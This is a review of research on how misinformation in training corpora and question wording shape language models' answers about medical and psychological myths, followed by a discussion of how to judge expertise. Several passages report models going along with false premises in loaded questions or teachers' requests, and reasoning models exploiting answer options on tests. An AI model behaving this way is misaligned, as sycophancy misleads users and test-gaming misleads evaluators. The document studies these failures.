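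Some pages also oppose well-established claims. Jia and colleagues looked at the true claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and prevents measles. Among the Dolma pages that took a side, 17% opposed the claim, mostly with personal stories.

### How far to trust the ratios

With samples of only 100 pages, a ratio of 31% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points in each direction even if every page took a side. The real margins are wider because GPT-4o labelled a substantial share of pages unclear. Many of these were junk, such as long lists of terms, and were often near-copies of one another. C4 is one of RedPajama's sources, yet the estimated number of pages supporting the claim that chelation therapy (a treatment for heavy-metal poisoning) cures cancer is 24 in C4 and zero in RedPajama.

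The labels are another source of error. Jia and colleagues report no human check of the labels on disputed claims, though they did check GPT-4o's grading of answers about medical abbreviations, in a different part of the paper, and found 98% agreement with two people. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested 21 models on 390 Reddit posts about cancer. GPT-4o caught 98% of the misinformation and had an F1 score of 89%. If that score refers to the misinformation class, about 18% of the posts it flagged contained no misinformation. Such false positives matter most for claims with few supporters, so mislabelled pages could account for much of the 4% for microchips.

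The three corpora differ in date, size and sources as well as filters, so the gaps between them don't show what any filter did. The twelve claims are not a random sample of medical beliefs, so their average would not indicate how much of the medical text in a corpus is wrong.

### Questions that assume the claim is true

For each claim, Jia and colleagues asked the models directly whether there was any evidence for it, and also asked a loaded question that assumed it was true, such as "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" One of the researchers read and sorted the answers. The table covers four general assistant models: Alpaca, Flan-T5, OLMo Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct.

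| Question | Denied the claim | Neutral | Supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 85% | 4% | 10% |
| Loaded | 54% | 13% | 31% |

With four models and twelve claims, each row apparently covers 48 answers, so support rose from about five answers to about fifteen.

When asked directly, all four models correctly answered that no reliable evidence supports chelation as a cancer treatment. When given the loaded question, Flan-T5 answered that doctors use it for cancer, while the answers from Alpaca and Llama suggested that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence. Alpaca and Flan-T5 also generated technical-sounding explanations of how vaccines contain microchips, though both had answered that they don't when asked directly.

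The training data may partly explain the difference. People who ask whether there is "any evidence" for a claim are often sceptical, and a page headed "How chelation treats cancer" probably comes from someone selling it. A model trained on both kinds of page could answer each question the way those pages usually do. But assistants also learn in post-training to go along with a user's request, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

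Jia and colleagues also tested medical models such as Meditron, whose developers had continued training a general model on clinical guidelines and research papers. These models still supported the claims in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to loaded ones. The medical models had different base models, so the figures don't show whether the medical text helped, but they suggest that adding specialist sources late in training leaves many popular claims in place.

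### The ratio against the raw count

Jia and colleagues tested whether the corpora predicted these answers by scoring each denial 0, each neutral answer 1 and each supportive answer 2. They summed the scores from both questions, so a model could score from 0 to 4 on each claim. These totals had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the support ratio and −0.20 with the number of supporting pages.

They describe neither correlation as strong. With only twelve claims, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers also split the claims into halves, which gives a clearer idea of how little data there is:

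| Model | Average score, lower half by ratio | Upper half by ratio | Lower half by count | Upper half by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo Instruct | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alpaca | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

If each half contained six claims, OLMo's gap is two points in total, which one answer changing from denial to support would produce. Alpaca's six-point gap is more convincing. Alpaca, OLMo Instruct and Flan-T5 also did not deny the claims about fluoride and magnets, which had the highest ratios across the corpora.

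The ratio of endorsements to rebuttals should in principle be the better predictor, because a model trained on 46,000 endorsements of a claim and 102,000 rebuttals should be more likely to deny it than one trained on 330 endorsements and 170 rebuttals. Jia and colleagues conclude that a disputed claim doesn't need to be frequent to spread to a model if too few pages debunk it. Their evidence supports this but is too limited to establish it. The famous myths with high counts are also the ones developers are most likely to have addressed in post-training.

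Frequency alone predicted accuracy much better for the medical abbreviations. Across 147 meanings, the estimated number of pages using an abbreviation in the right sense had a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.72 with the models' accuracy. People don't dispute that "HTN" stands for hypertension, so the number of pages is a good measure of what a model could have learned.

### Where the supporting pages come from

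Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the supporting pages in Dolma into nine types of source, based on each page's web address and first 5,000 characters. Most were commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few were peer-reviewed papers, clinicians' forums or medical encyclopaedias. Research papers weren't scarce in Dolma's medical text overall, since they supplied a median of 46% of the pages for the abbreviations in one test set.

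This is the best evidence so far that source weights could shift the balance on disputed medical claims. A developer could remove many endorsements by giving commercial health sites less weight, and would add few by giving research papers more. But the researchers report sources only for pages that support the claims. News articles presumably supply many of the rebuttals as well, so dropping news to remove endorsements might leave the ratio of endorsements to rebuttals unchanged or make it worse.

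The pattern also depends on which claims the researchers chose. They picked claims that medical research has rejected or failed to support, so few research papers are likely to endorse them. A belief that some specialists share, or that specialists held until recently, could have very different sources.

### How little misinformation makes a difference

A correlation between pages and answers can't show that the pages caused the answers. To test that, researchers have to add false claims to the training data in known amounts, as Alber and colleagues did with medical misinformation in a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data raised harmful completions by 4.8% when the researchers used prompts designed to provoke them. Scores on standard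 language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the increase.

A dose of 0.001% would be 23 million tokens in a corpus the size of Dolma. Assuming a typical page has 1,000 tokens, the 46,000 pages blaming vaccines for autism contain twice that. This myth may therefore already be present at a dose that had a measurable effect in an experiment. The two situations are not equivalent, because Dolma also contains far more pages rejecting the myth.

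In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied how much of the text on a topic was false, which is closer to the support ratio. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 settled questions, such as the capital of France. The passages ranged in style from social media posts to academic prose, and each gave either the right answer or a plausible wrong one.

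| False share of the passages | Models' preference for the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55% |

The models favored the truth more than the passages alone would predict, probably because they had already learned the right answers in their original pretraining. A model has no such prior knowledge of a disputed medical claim if its training data includes both endorsements and rebuttals from the beginning. Churina and colleagues also found that a model's preference usually changed abruptly, after long periods of little movement.

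### What medical filters measure now

No published study appears to have removed the pages that endorse disputed medical claims, retrained a model and compared its answers. Developers filter medical text, but by other criteria.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, filtered French medical web pages and trained new models on the results. The models were encoders, which label and classify text instead of writing it. The most effective single filter measured how much of a page consists of medical terms:

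**medical-term density = characters in medical terms ÷ all characters**

Keeping only pages with a density of at least 0.1 raised the models' normalised score on seven language tasks from 45 to 78, compared with 59 for a strict filter on educational quality. Using both filters gave 81. The tasks involved recognising medical terms and sorting documents by specialty or diagnosis. An advertisement for chelation therapy could have the same density as a report of a trial that found no benefit. The team also had a language model rewrite pages to be denser, with strict instructions to preserve their medical content. Following those instructions would presumably preserve false claims too.

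*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) compares medical datasets by how well models trained on them answer medical exam questions. As with other benchmark comparisons, the models that score higher may still produce false claims, such as that magnets relieve arthritis.

The closest thing to a filter for accuracy is the scoring that Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025) describe in *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*. They extracted 11.5 million medical documents from a deduplicated version of RedPajama and had Llama 3.1 70B rate each from 1 to 5 for medical relevance, for precision and factual detail, and for safety. The model gave 68% of the documents the top score for precision. Three clinicians reviewed 60 documents to check the relevance and safety ratings, but the researchers left out precision because people can't judge it consistently without reference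 material.

A clinician can recognise at a glance that a page is about arthritis, but may have to look up the trials to judge whether it is right about magnets. No team could do that for 11.5 million documents. A model can judge the pages quickly, but it relies partly on what it learned in its own pretraining. The clinicians did check Llama on safety, and found that it missed a small number of serious problems.

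### Removing endorsements or adding refutations

A developer could lower a claim's support ratio by deleting pages that endorse it or adding pages that refute it. A filter meant to delete endorsements might easily delete some rebuttals by mistake, because rebuttals quote the claims they reject. Suppose it deletes 90% of the endorsements and 10% of the rebuttals. These percentages are invented, but the starting figures are the estimates for Dolma.

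| Claim | Endorsements left | Rebuttals left | Support ratio before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 4,600 | 92,000 | 31% | 5% |
| Magnets relieve arthritis | 33 | 153 | 66% | 18% |

Even a crude filter would greatly improve the ratios. But for magnets it would leave fewer than 200 relevant pages in 2.3 trillion tokens, perhaps too few for a model to learn anything about the question. The model could then rely on what it had learned about similar treatments.

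Adding refutations takes relatively few pages for obscure claims, which tend to have few rebuttals, but removal is more practical for famous ones. To bring the magnet claim down to 5% without deleting anything, a developer would need to add about 6,100 opposing pages or include each of the existing 170 about 37 times. For the claim that vaccines cause autism, it would take about 770,000 more pages.

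Both methods assume that the ratio determines the model's answer, but accurate training text doesn't always produce the most accurate model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares two ways of filtering claims out of fine-tuning data. Filtering by the model's own judgement left more unsupported claims in the data than filtering against reliable documents, but the resulting model made fewer factual errors.

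Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, tested refutations in post-training. They collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers, paired each with a correction, and mixed the pairs into ordinary question-and-answer data, where they made up 5% of the total. After fine-tuning on this mixture, four models rejected an average of 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. When the team used only health claims, the model rejected 84% of new false claims about health, 69% of those about science and 62% of those about politics, so it had learned something more general than the individual claims in its training data.

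All 200 test claims were false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a high share of these examples might make models refuse legitimate questions. Raising the share to 20% increased one model's rejections from 79% to 85% but lowered its MMLU score by 2.7 points. The format may also matter, since these examples trained the model to answer a false claim with its correction, whereas in Slocum and colleagues' experiment, a notice that a document was false did little to stop models absorbing plausible claims.

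*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared removal and correction more directly, though not on a medical claim. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people for various offences and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires, but Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Tian and Rizoiu continued training a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text in their place, which is similar to removing them. They then asked the model for summaries and briefings about the fires, and separately checked whether it put the number of people charged below 50 and below 100.

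| Training text | Answers claiming arson arrests | Wrong decisions about the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 68 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 48 of 96 |

Removing the story stopped the model from repeating it, but the model still made many wrong decisions because it had to guess the number. Corrected posts reduced those errors, although no model reported the correct figure, 24, by the end of training. The experiment covered only one story, with three training runs for each kind of text.

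Tian and Rizoiu also varied the number and the wording separately. The model still learned the false story from passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but described the people as arrested for arson, and it repeated that story in 58% of its answers. A filter that checked medical pages only for wrong numbers could similarly miss misleading claims.

Correcting a model later may be less effective than changing the mixture beforehand. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities and then trained them on the true ones. They tested the models with a game in which a fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities, based on the models' yes-or-no answers. When false statements had replaced the true ones in the earlier training, the corrected models answered at least 96% of direct questions correctly, but the game produced the right city only 10.8% of the time,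 no better than guessing. Models that had never trained on the false capitals scored 88.4% in the game after the same correction. When false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they do on the web, the corrected models still scored 82.7%.

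## Tests of whether finished models repeat popular misconceptions

Few researchers can count the claims in a training corpus or retrain a model with some of those claims removed. Quizzing a finished model is much easier, and many teams have done it. Their results depend heavily on how they word the questions and score the answers, and many factors besides the pretraining mixture affect the scores.

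### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The paper defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high probability given the model's training text. GPT-3's answer that knuckle-cracking may cause arthritis is probably one. Its wrong answer to 1,241 × 123 is not, because the model had failed to learn the pattern in its data. A model that predicts web text better should therefore make fewer arithmetic errors but produce more imitative falsehoods.

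The researchers tried draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. The scores therefore measure how well models answer questions chosen to mislead them, not how often they err in ordinary use.

| Who answered | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37% | 14% |
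| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 20% | 18% |
| The same model, prompted to be truthful | 58% | 21% |
| The same model, prompted to be untruthful | 13% | 11% |
| One person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

An answer such as "No comment" counts as true but not informative. The human figure comes from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with a suggested limit of two minutes each. It is weak evidence of how many of these misconceptions the public holds.

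Larger models gave fewer true answers, both in GPT-3 and other model families, partly because small models often gave uninformative answers that were still true. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size.

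Evasion can't fully explain this result, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which allows no empty answers. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. This suggests that the larger models had learned both the misconceptions and ordinary facts more thoroughly.

### How the trend reversed

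Within months, other developers had tested models whose multiple-choice scores rose again at the largest sizes. Anthropic had post-trained one of these models to behave as if every conversation began with a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, larger versions still scored lower than smaller ones.

*New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by TruthfulQA's creators, reported that the highest scorers were by then often the most capable models overall, and that the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Even base models, which have had no post-training, seemed to improve with size, although the creators were unsure whether this held when models wrote their own answers.

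Among models with similar scores on general tests such as MMLU, base models did substantially worse on TruthfulQA than chat models, which have had post-training. If an assistant rarely repeats myths, that may therefore be due as much to post-training as to its pretraining data.

### Clues in the wording of the answers

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could look for the odd one out. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models did better on it, which suggests that they had not gained much from the extra options.

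In the new version, an answer's wording also gives clues to whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer by six surface features: the number of negative words, whether it opens with one, hedging, length, average word length and variety of vocabulary. A classifier using only these features separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the count of negative words lowered accuracy to 62.5%, the largest drop from removing any single feature.

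Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation is often appropriate here, since the natural reply to a question built on a myth is "No". But a model that had only learned to contradict and hedge could also score well, even if it could not identify myths. The team removed pairs until the classifier did little better than guessing, which left 476 of the 790. Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on the shorter test (a rank correlation of 0.92, within the range for random subsets of that size), although the clues could still have raised all the scores.

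Open-ended questions avoid this problem and may matter more for newer models. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models with and without answer options and found that those trained to reason at length were especially good at exploiting the options.

### Two questionnaires with opposite results

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports that people made fewer errors about autism than three AI assistants did. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports the reverse for popular psychology.

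| | Autism | Psychology |
|---|---|---|
| People | 178 in Spain, nearly 90% with a degree | 150 psychology students from an earlier study |
| Models | GPT-4, Claude, Gemini | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two Llama models |
| Statements | 18 myths and 10 facts, two of them repeats | 50 myths |
| Basis for the correct answers | Research literature, a diagnostic manual and Spanish official documents | A 2009 book debunking the myths |
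| How people answered | Five-point scale, with 4 or 5 counted as agreement | Whether they believed each statement |
| How models answered | Converted to a percentage of agreement | "True" or "False", then an explanation |
| Reported errors, people | 36.2% | 63% and 51% in two sets of results |
| Reported errors, models | 41.6%, 44.1% and 48.7% (average 44.8%) | 8%, 8%, 22% and 24% |

The two sets of models are too similar to explain the disagreement. The autism study's scoring is a more likely cause, because its headline error rate of 36.2% doesn't match its detailed results. On average, 22% of people agreed with each myth and 72% with each fact, which gives an error rate of about 24%.

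The published figure is much closer to about 37%, people's average agreement with all the statements, including the true ones. If the researchers averaged agreement this way, someone who accepted every fact and rejected every myth would get an "error rate" of 36% (10 of 28). The models' higher figures would then show only that they agreed more often, possibly with the true statements. The paper gives no item-by-item results for the models, so readers can't recalculate their errors.

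The conversion to percentages may also have penalised models for cautious answers. A person who chose 2 or 3 on the five-point scale counted as not agreeing at all, while a model that gave a statement 30% agreement would add 30% to the average. Many of the myths are sweeping, such as "They do not adapt to changes", and invite a qualified answer.

The choice of statements affected the human scores too. The psychology book collected myths because they are widespread, whereas the autism questionnaire included blunt claims such as "Autistic people do not communicate", which only 20% of participants accepted. About a fifth of those participants also had a close relationship with an autistic person. The psychology students' education is less likely to explain their high error rate, since earlier surveys using the same myths found that education made little difference.

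The psychology test favours models because answering "False" every time would earn a perfect score. Its answer key is also debatable in places. For example, it counts "Psychiatric labels stigmatize and cause harm to people" as false, but whether that is correct depends on how strictly one reads the statement. Neither study polled specialists, so both measured agreement with a research team's or a book's reading of the evidence. Even so, the psychology result is the more credible of the two, and the autism study doesn't establish that assistants are more prone to misconceptions than people.

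### Direct questions and requests for help

*Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 20 myths and 16 facts about the brain and learning. Two raters entered each item into each model seven times. The models misjudged 26% to 27% of the myths, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of educators in earlier studies. They misjudged only 6% to 17% of the facts, so they weren't simply rejecting every statement.

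The team then rewrote each myth as a teacher's request for help. For example, the teacher asked which foods to ban to keep pupils focused, rather than whether children are less attentive after sugary snacks.

| How the researchers presented the myths | Errors |
|---|---|
| As a statement to judge | 26–27% |
| Within a teacher's request | 51–66% |
| Within a request, with an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions | 14–24% |

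Instructing the models to rely on scientific evidence helped only a little. In the requests, a model made an error if it failed to point out the misconception, a stricter standard than not endorsing it. But the models could identify most of the myths they had let pass (last row). Richter and colleagues attribute the failures to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user seems to think. Jia and colleagues found a similar gap between direct and loaded questions about medical claims.

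The user's tone and the requested answer length also affect how well models resist false claims. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) examined 17 models in English, French and Spanish using *Phare*, a set of tests from the company Giskard. Ten models rejected false claims significantly less often when the user sounded confident, with drops of up to 15%. Eleven resisted misinformation less well, with drops of up to 20%, when told to answer briefly in the system instruction, which contains the developer's standing directions to the model.

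Newer tests continue both lines of work. *Determining the Educational Neuroscience Literacy of Generative AI* (2026) tested five assistants on 41 statements in English and Turkish. It reports that they did well on the brain's structure and functions, in contrast to their answers on neuromyths. *XYBench* (2026) uses practical questions that contain a misconception, taken from WikiHow and the programming site Stack Overflow, and has a language model grade the replies. When its developers tried two other models as graders, the models' agreement with human graders ranged from fair to very good, depending on what they were judging (Cohen's kappa of 0.38 to 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One of the two models too readily credited replies with spotting the misconception.

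The autism, psychology and neuromyth studies all tested models from 2025 or earlier, which today's assistants have long surpassed, so their error rates are probably out of date. The effect of wording may persist in newer models, because it depends on how an assistant responds to its user as well as on what it has learned.

A model can evidently do well on a test of a field's findings and still help a teacher plan lessons around a myth. Richter and colleagues cite an experiment in which models and neuroscientists had to tell real abstracts from versions with altered results. The models were right 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%.

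### What comes between the mixture and the answer

GPT-3's results show that a model's score can change substantially without any change to its training data. GPT-3 gave true answers 13% of the time with one prompt and 58% with another, and most of that gain came from declining to answer. Commercial assistants usually have system instructions that users can't see, and developers may change them without retraining the model.

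Retrieved text has a similar effect. When the psychology study added one web passage to each question, Llama 4's rate of accepting myths fell from 8% to zero, while Gemini's rose from 8% to 10%. In a further test, three of the four models' answers depended heavily on which side the passage took. Given passages that a model had written in support of each myth, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths and Gemini 51%, but Llama 4 accepted only 4%. Given passages against the myths, three of the four models accepted none.

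Post-training makes these tests even harder to interpret, because developers can train a model on questions like those in TruthfulQA. An assistant that rejects the sugar myth might have learned to do so from medical papers, human raters or a search result. Developers rarely publish enough about their data for outsiders to tell which.

### Base models trained on different text

To isolate the effect of the data mixture, researchers could train base models on differently filtered text and ask them the same questions about myths, with no post-training or web search. Gao and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind while testing web addresses as labels. They trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens from each of three web datasets.

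| Training text | TruthfulQA | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA, trained with web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 32.0% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| RefinedWeb | 36.7% | 53.2% | 38.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 35.2% | 55.7% | 38.5% |

The last two rows are the most informative because DataComp-LM's quality classifier selected DCLM-Baseline from RefinedWeb. The filter raised the average score by 2.5 points but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.5. This is consistent with a filter improving general knowledge without reducing misconceptions, but the evidence is weak. Each TruthfulQA score comes from a single training run and, with 817 questions, has a margin of error of about three points. Stricter filtering raised the TruthfulQA score instead of lowering it further, and training with web addresses nearly eliminated the differences between datasets.

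The TruthfulQA score also fell during training on DCLM-Baseline, from 39.1% after 16 billion tokens to 35.2% at the end, while the average rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. This resembles the original finding that models that predict web text better repeat more falsehoods. But the score partly recovered with longer training, and models of other sizes showed no steady trend.

Lin and colleagues' results allow a rougher comparison among base models of similar size. GPT-2, trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, gave true answers to 29% of the questions. A small GPT-3 model did so for 32%, and GPT-Neo, whose training text, The Pile, includes many academic papers, did so for 38%. The order reverses when only answers that were both true and informative are counted, with GPT-2 at 21%, GPT-3 at 19% and GPT-Neo at 16%. The models differed in more than their data, so neither order shows which training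 text was better.

A more decisive test would include true popular beliefs as well as false ones, so that a model couldn't score well by contradicting everything. It would also need several training runs per dataset and a count of the pages for and against each claim. The psychology study suggests an alternative that takes less compute: continue pretraining an open model such as OLMo 2 on text that supports or refutes particular myths, then ask it about them again.

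## Who counts as an expert: lay knowledge, credentials and independent agreement

Anyone who tests a model for popular misconceptions has to decide whose answers are correct, and usually relies on people with credentials. Credentials were an unreliable guide in Cumbria, a sheep-farming county in northern England, after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne (1992) used long interviews with hill farmers to trace what they and the government's scientists each got right and wrong.

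In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the Cumbrian hills. Government scientists at first expected no effects. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. The scientists were confident that the ban would last about three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports* (2018), the last controls ended on 1 June 2012, almost 26 years after the ban began.

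The scientists had relied on studies of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. Lambs on such soil would eat contaminated grass once and then recover. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the lambs kept eating contaminated grass. Scientists, not the farmers, worked out the mistake over the next two years, although some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known at the time and that the government had ignored them.

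What the farmers knew about was sheep and grazing.

| Question | Scientists and officials | Farmers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long would the ban last? | About three weeks | No forecast recorded | Years, and on some farms decades |
| Could researchers test a soil treatment on sheep in fenced plots? | Yes | No, hill sheep lose condition when fenced in | Researchers quietly gave up, for the reason the farmers had given |
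| Could lambs wait on the cleaner valley grass? | Yes | No, they would strip it within days | The valleys had too little grass |
| Where did the caesium come from? | Chernobyl | Many suspected Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site | About half came from Chernobyl |

The last row is the most complicated. Scientists had ruled out Sellafield as the source by comparing two forms of caesium, which occur in a ratio of about 2 to 1 in fresh Chernobyl fallout and 10 to 1 in Sellafield's older material. They later admitted that about half the caesium came from sources other than Chernobyl, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. The farmers were partly right, but some of their reasons were poor. One thought steam from the cooling towers had contaminated the hills it touched, and some believed the authorities had been waiting for an accident to blame.

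Many farmers also pointed out that the lasting contamination formed a crescent near Sellafield. But in 2012 the Food Standards Agency counted 327 farms still under restriction in North Wales, far from Sellafield, and only eight in Cumbria. Upland soil probably explains the persistence better than Sellafield does.

### Five ways to judge an expert

The farmers had to judge scientists whose chemistry they couldn't check. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between specialists who disagree. He defines an expert as someone who holds far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions. A reputation for expertise isn't enough. He lists five kinds of evidence:

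1. the arguments each specialist gives, and how well each answers the other's;
2. agreement from other specialists;
3. other specialists' assessments of the two, including formal credentials;
4. signs of interests or biases;
5. each specialist's track record.

Goldman illustrates bias with a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

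He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because laypeople can often check a prediction once its date arrives. In 2001, only someone with specialist knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. A farmer who knew no soil chemistry could likewise check the three-week forecast by seeing that the ban had not ended.

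### Ten reports or ten copies

Goldman objects that counting how many specialists agree can mislead a layperson, even though it seems easier than other ways of identifying experts. A guru's followers will repeat whatever the guru believes, so a thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

The reasoning uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each independent report multiplies the odds:

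**new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)**

If each report is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, ten independent reports multiply the odds that the claim is true by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That raises a probability of 50% to 99.9%. If nine of the ten people copied the first, the ten reports together only double the odds, which raises the probability from 50% to 67%.

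For a second person, Y, who may have been influenced by the first, X, the multiplier is

**chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false**

When one source, Y, agrees with another, X, the agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong, for example because Y ran a separate experiment or checked X's reasons. A follower who always agrees has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 1 and so adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees 40% of the time whether or not X is right. Partial independence still adds some evidence. If the first of ten reports doubles the odds that a claim is true and each of the other nine raises them by a tenth, together they multiply the odds by about 4.7.

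Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. He would not advise a layperson to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

Dependence between reports can make some of them redundant. It can also make a group less competent than its own members, as *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* discusses. For example, three people might each answer six of ten questions correctly. If all three are right about the same four questions, and only one is right about each of the other six, the majority is right about only four.

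The sugar example shows how hard it is to recognise a copy. If 200 websites reprint an agency's statement, they count as one report, and removing duplicate text treats them that way. A thousand parents' stories look independent because each parent watched a different child. But if parents expect sugar to cause wild behaviour, and parties make children wild anyway, most would tell the same story even if sugar had no effect, so each story's multiplier would be close to 1.

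Small errors in that multiplier can have a large effect. If someone wrongly treated the thousand stories as independent and gave each a multiplier of 1.01, the stories together would multiply the odds by about 21,000. The 23 blinded studies in the 1995 meta-analysis are much more plausibly independent, because different children took part and nobody observing them knew who had eaten sugar.

### Whether a layperson can check independence

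The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and argues that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A copied opinion can be informative. If a careful doctor adopts a colleague's diagnosis without repeating the tests, the doctor's trust is evidence that the colleague is competent. A website that reprints only statements from reliable agencies adds some evidence in the same way, though less than a new trial would.

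Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, raises a more practical difficulty. Scientists constantly and rightly depend on one another. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and co-authors often can't repeat each other's work. Telling healthy dependence from groupthink takes detailed knowledge of the field, which laypeople lack. People who reject climate science exploit this by conceding that most specialists disagree with them but claiming that the specialists' agreement isn't independent.

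Levy similarly objects to judging specialists by their arguments, because a well-prepared lobbyist may debate better than a scientist. He thinks people do use Goldman's criteria, but only to extend trust from sources they already accept to new ones, so someone who starts with bad sources will come to trust more bad sources.

This is a fair description of quality classifiers, although Levy doesn't discuss them. A classifier can't correct a badly chosen reference set, so someone has to justify that choice separately, as Wikipedia's editors try to do with written rules about sources.

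### Experience instead of credentials

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) define expertise by experience rather than qualifications. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field's knowledge, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss the field intelligently with its practitioners. On this view, the Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep, in some respects more than the ministry's scientists had.

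Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that anyone might be an expert. They expect to find uncertified experts in small specialist groups. They also give scientists no special authority outside their own specialisms, so a physicist's opinion about sheep would count as an ordinary citizen's. Collins and Evans later described their theory as an argument against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts.

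The theory also implies that the scientists in Cumbria should have learned how to talk to farmers, or that someone who understood both sides should have translated. Either would have been enough without the farmers learning radiochemistry.

Some existing filters mark down the practical knowledge that Collins and Evans want to recognise. GPT-3's filter, for example, gave low scores to home inspectors' pages.

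Collins and Evans acknowledge that experience alone doesn't make someone an expert. People have long experience of lying in bed without being experts at it, and an astrologer may have mastered a difficult skill that is no use for predicting the future. They also admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to decide which fields are legitimate, beyond asking whether a field's knowledge is continuous with the relevant science.

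Experience is also a poor guide to general claims about causes when it offers no comparison. A farmer who fences in hill sheep soon sees them lose condition, and can compare them with sheep on the open hill. A parent who sees a child run around after eating cake can't see how the child would have behaved at the same party without it. The parent may know best when that child gets restless and still be wrong about why. Most parents have this experience, so they aren't a small specialist group either.

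Collins and Evans also argue that specialists working on a disputed question usually become certain more slowly than the scientists around them, who learn about the work from summaries. Textbooks then leave out most of the argument. A model trained on many textbooks and news reports but few research papers could therefore learn the specialists' conclusion with more confidence than the specialists have.

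### Knowers whom others wrongly discount

Philosophers use the term epistemic injustice for wrongs done to people as knowers, such as giving someone's word too little weight because of prejudice about their class, sex or race. On this view, the scientists who ignored the farmers' warning about fences ruined their own experiment and also wronged the farmers by treating competent people as if they had nothing to contribute.

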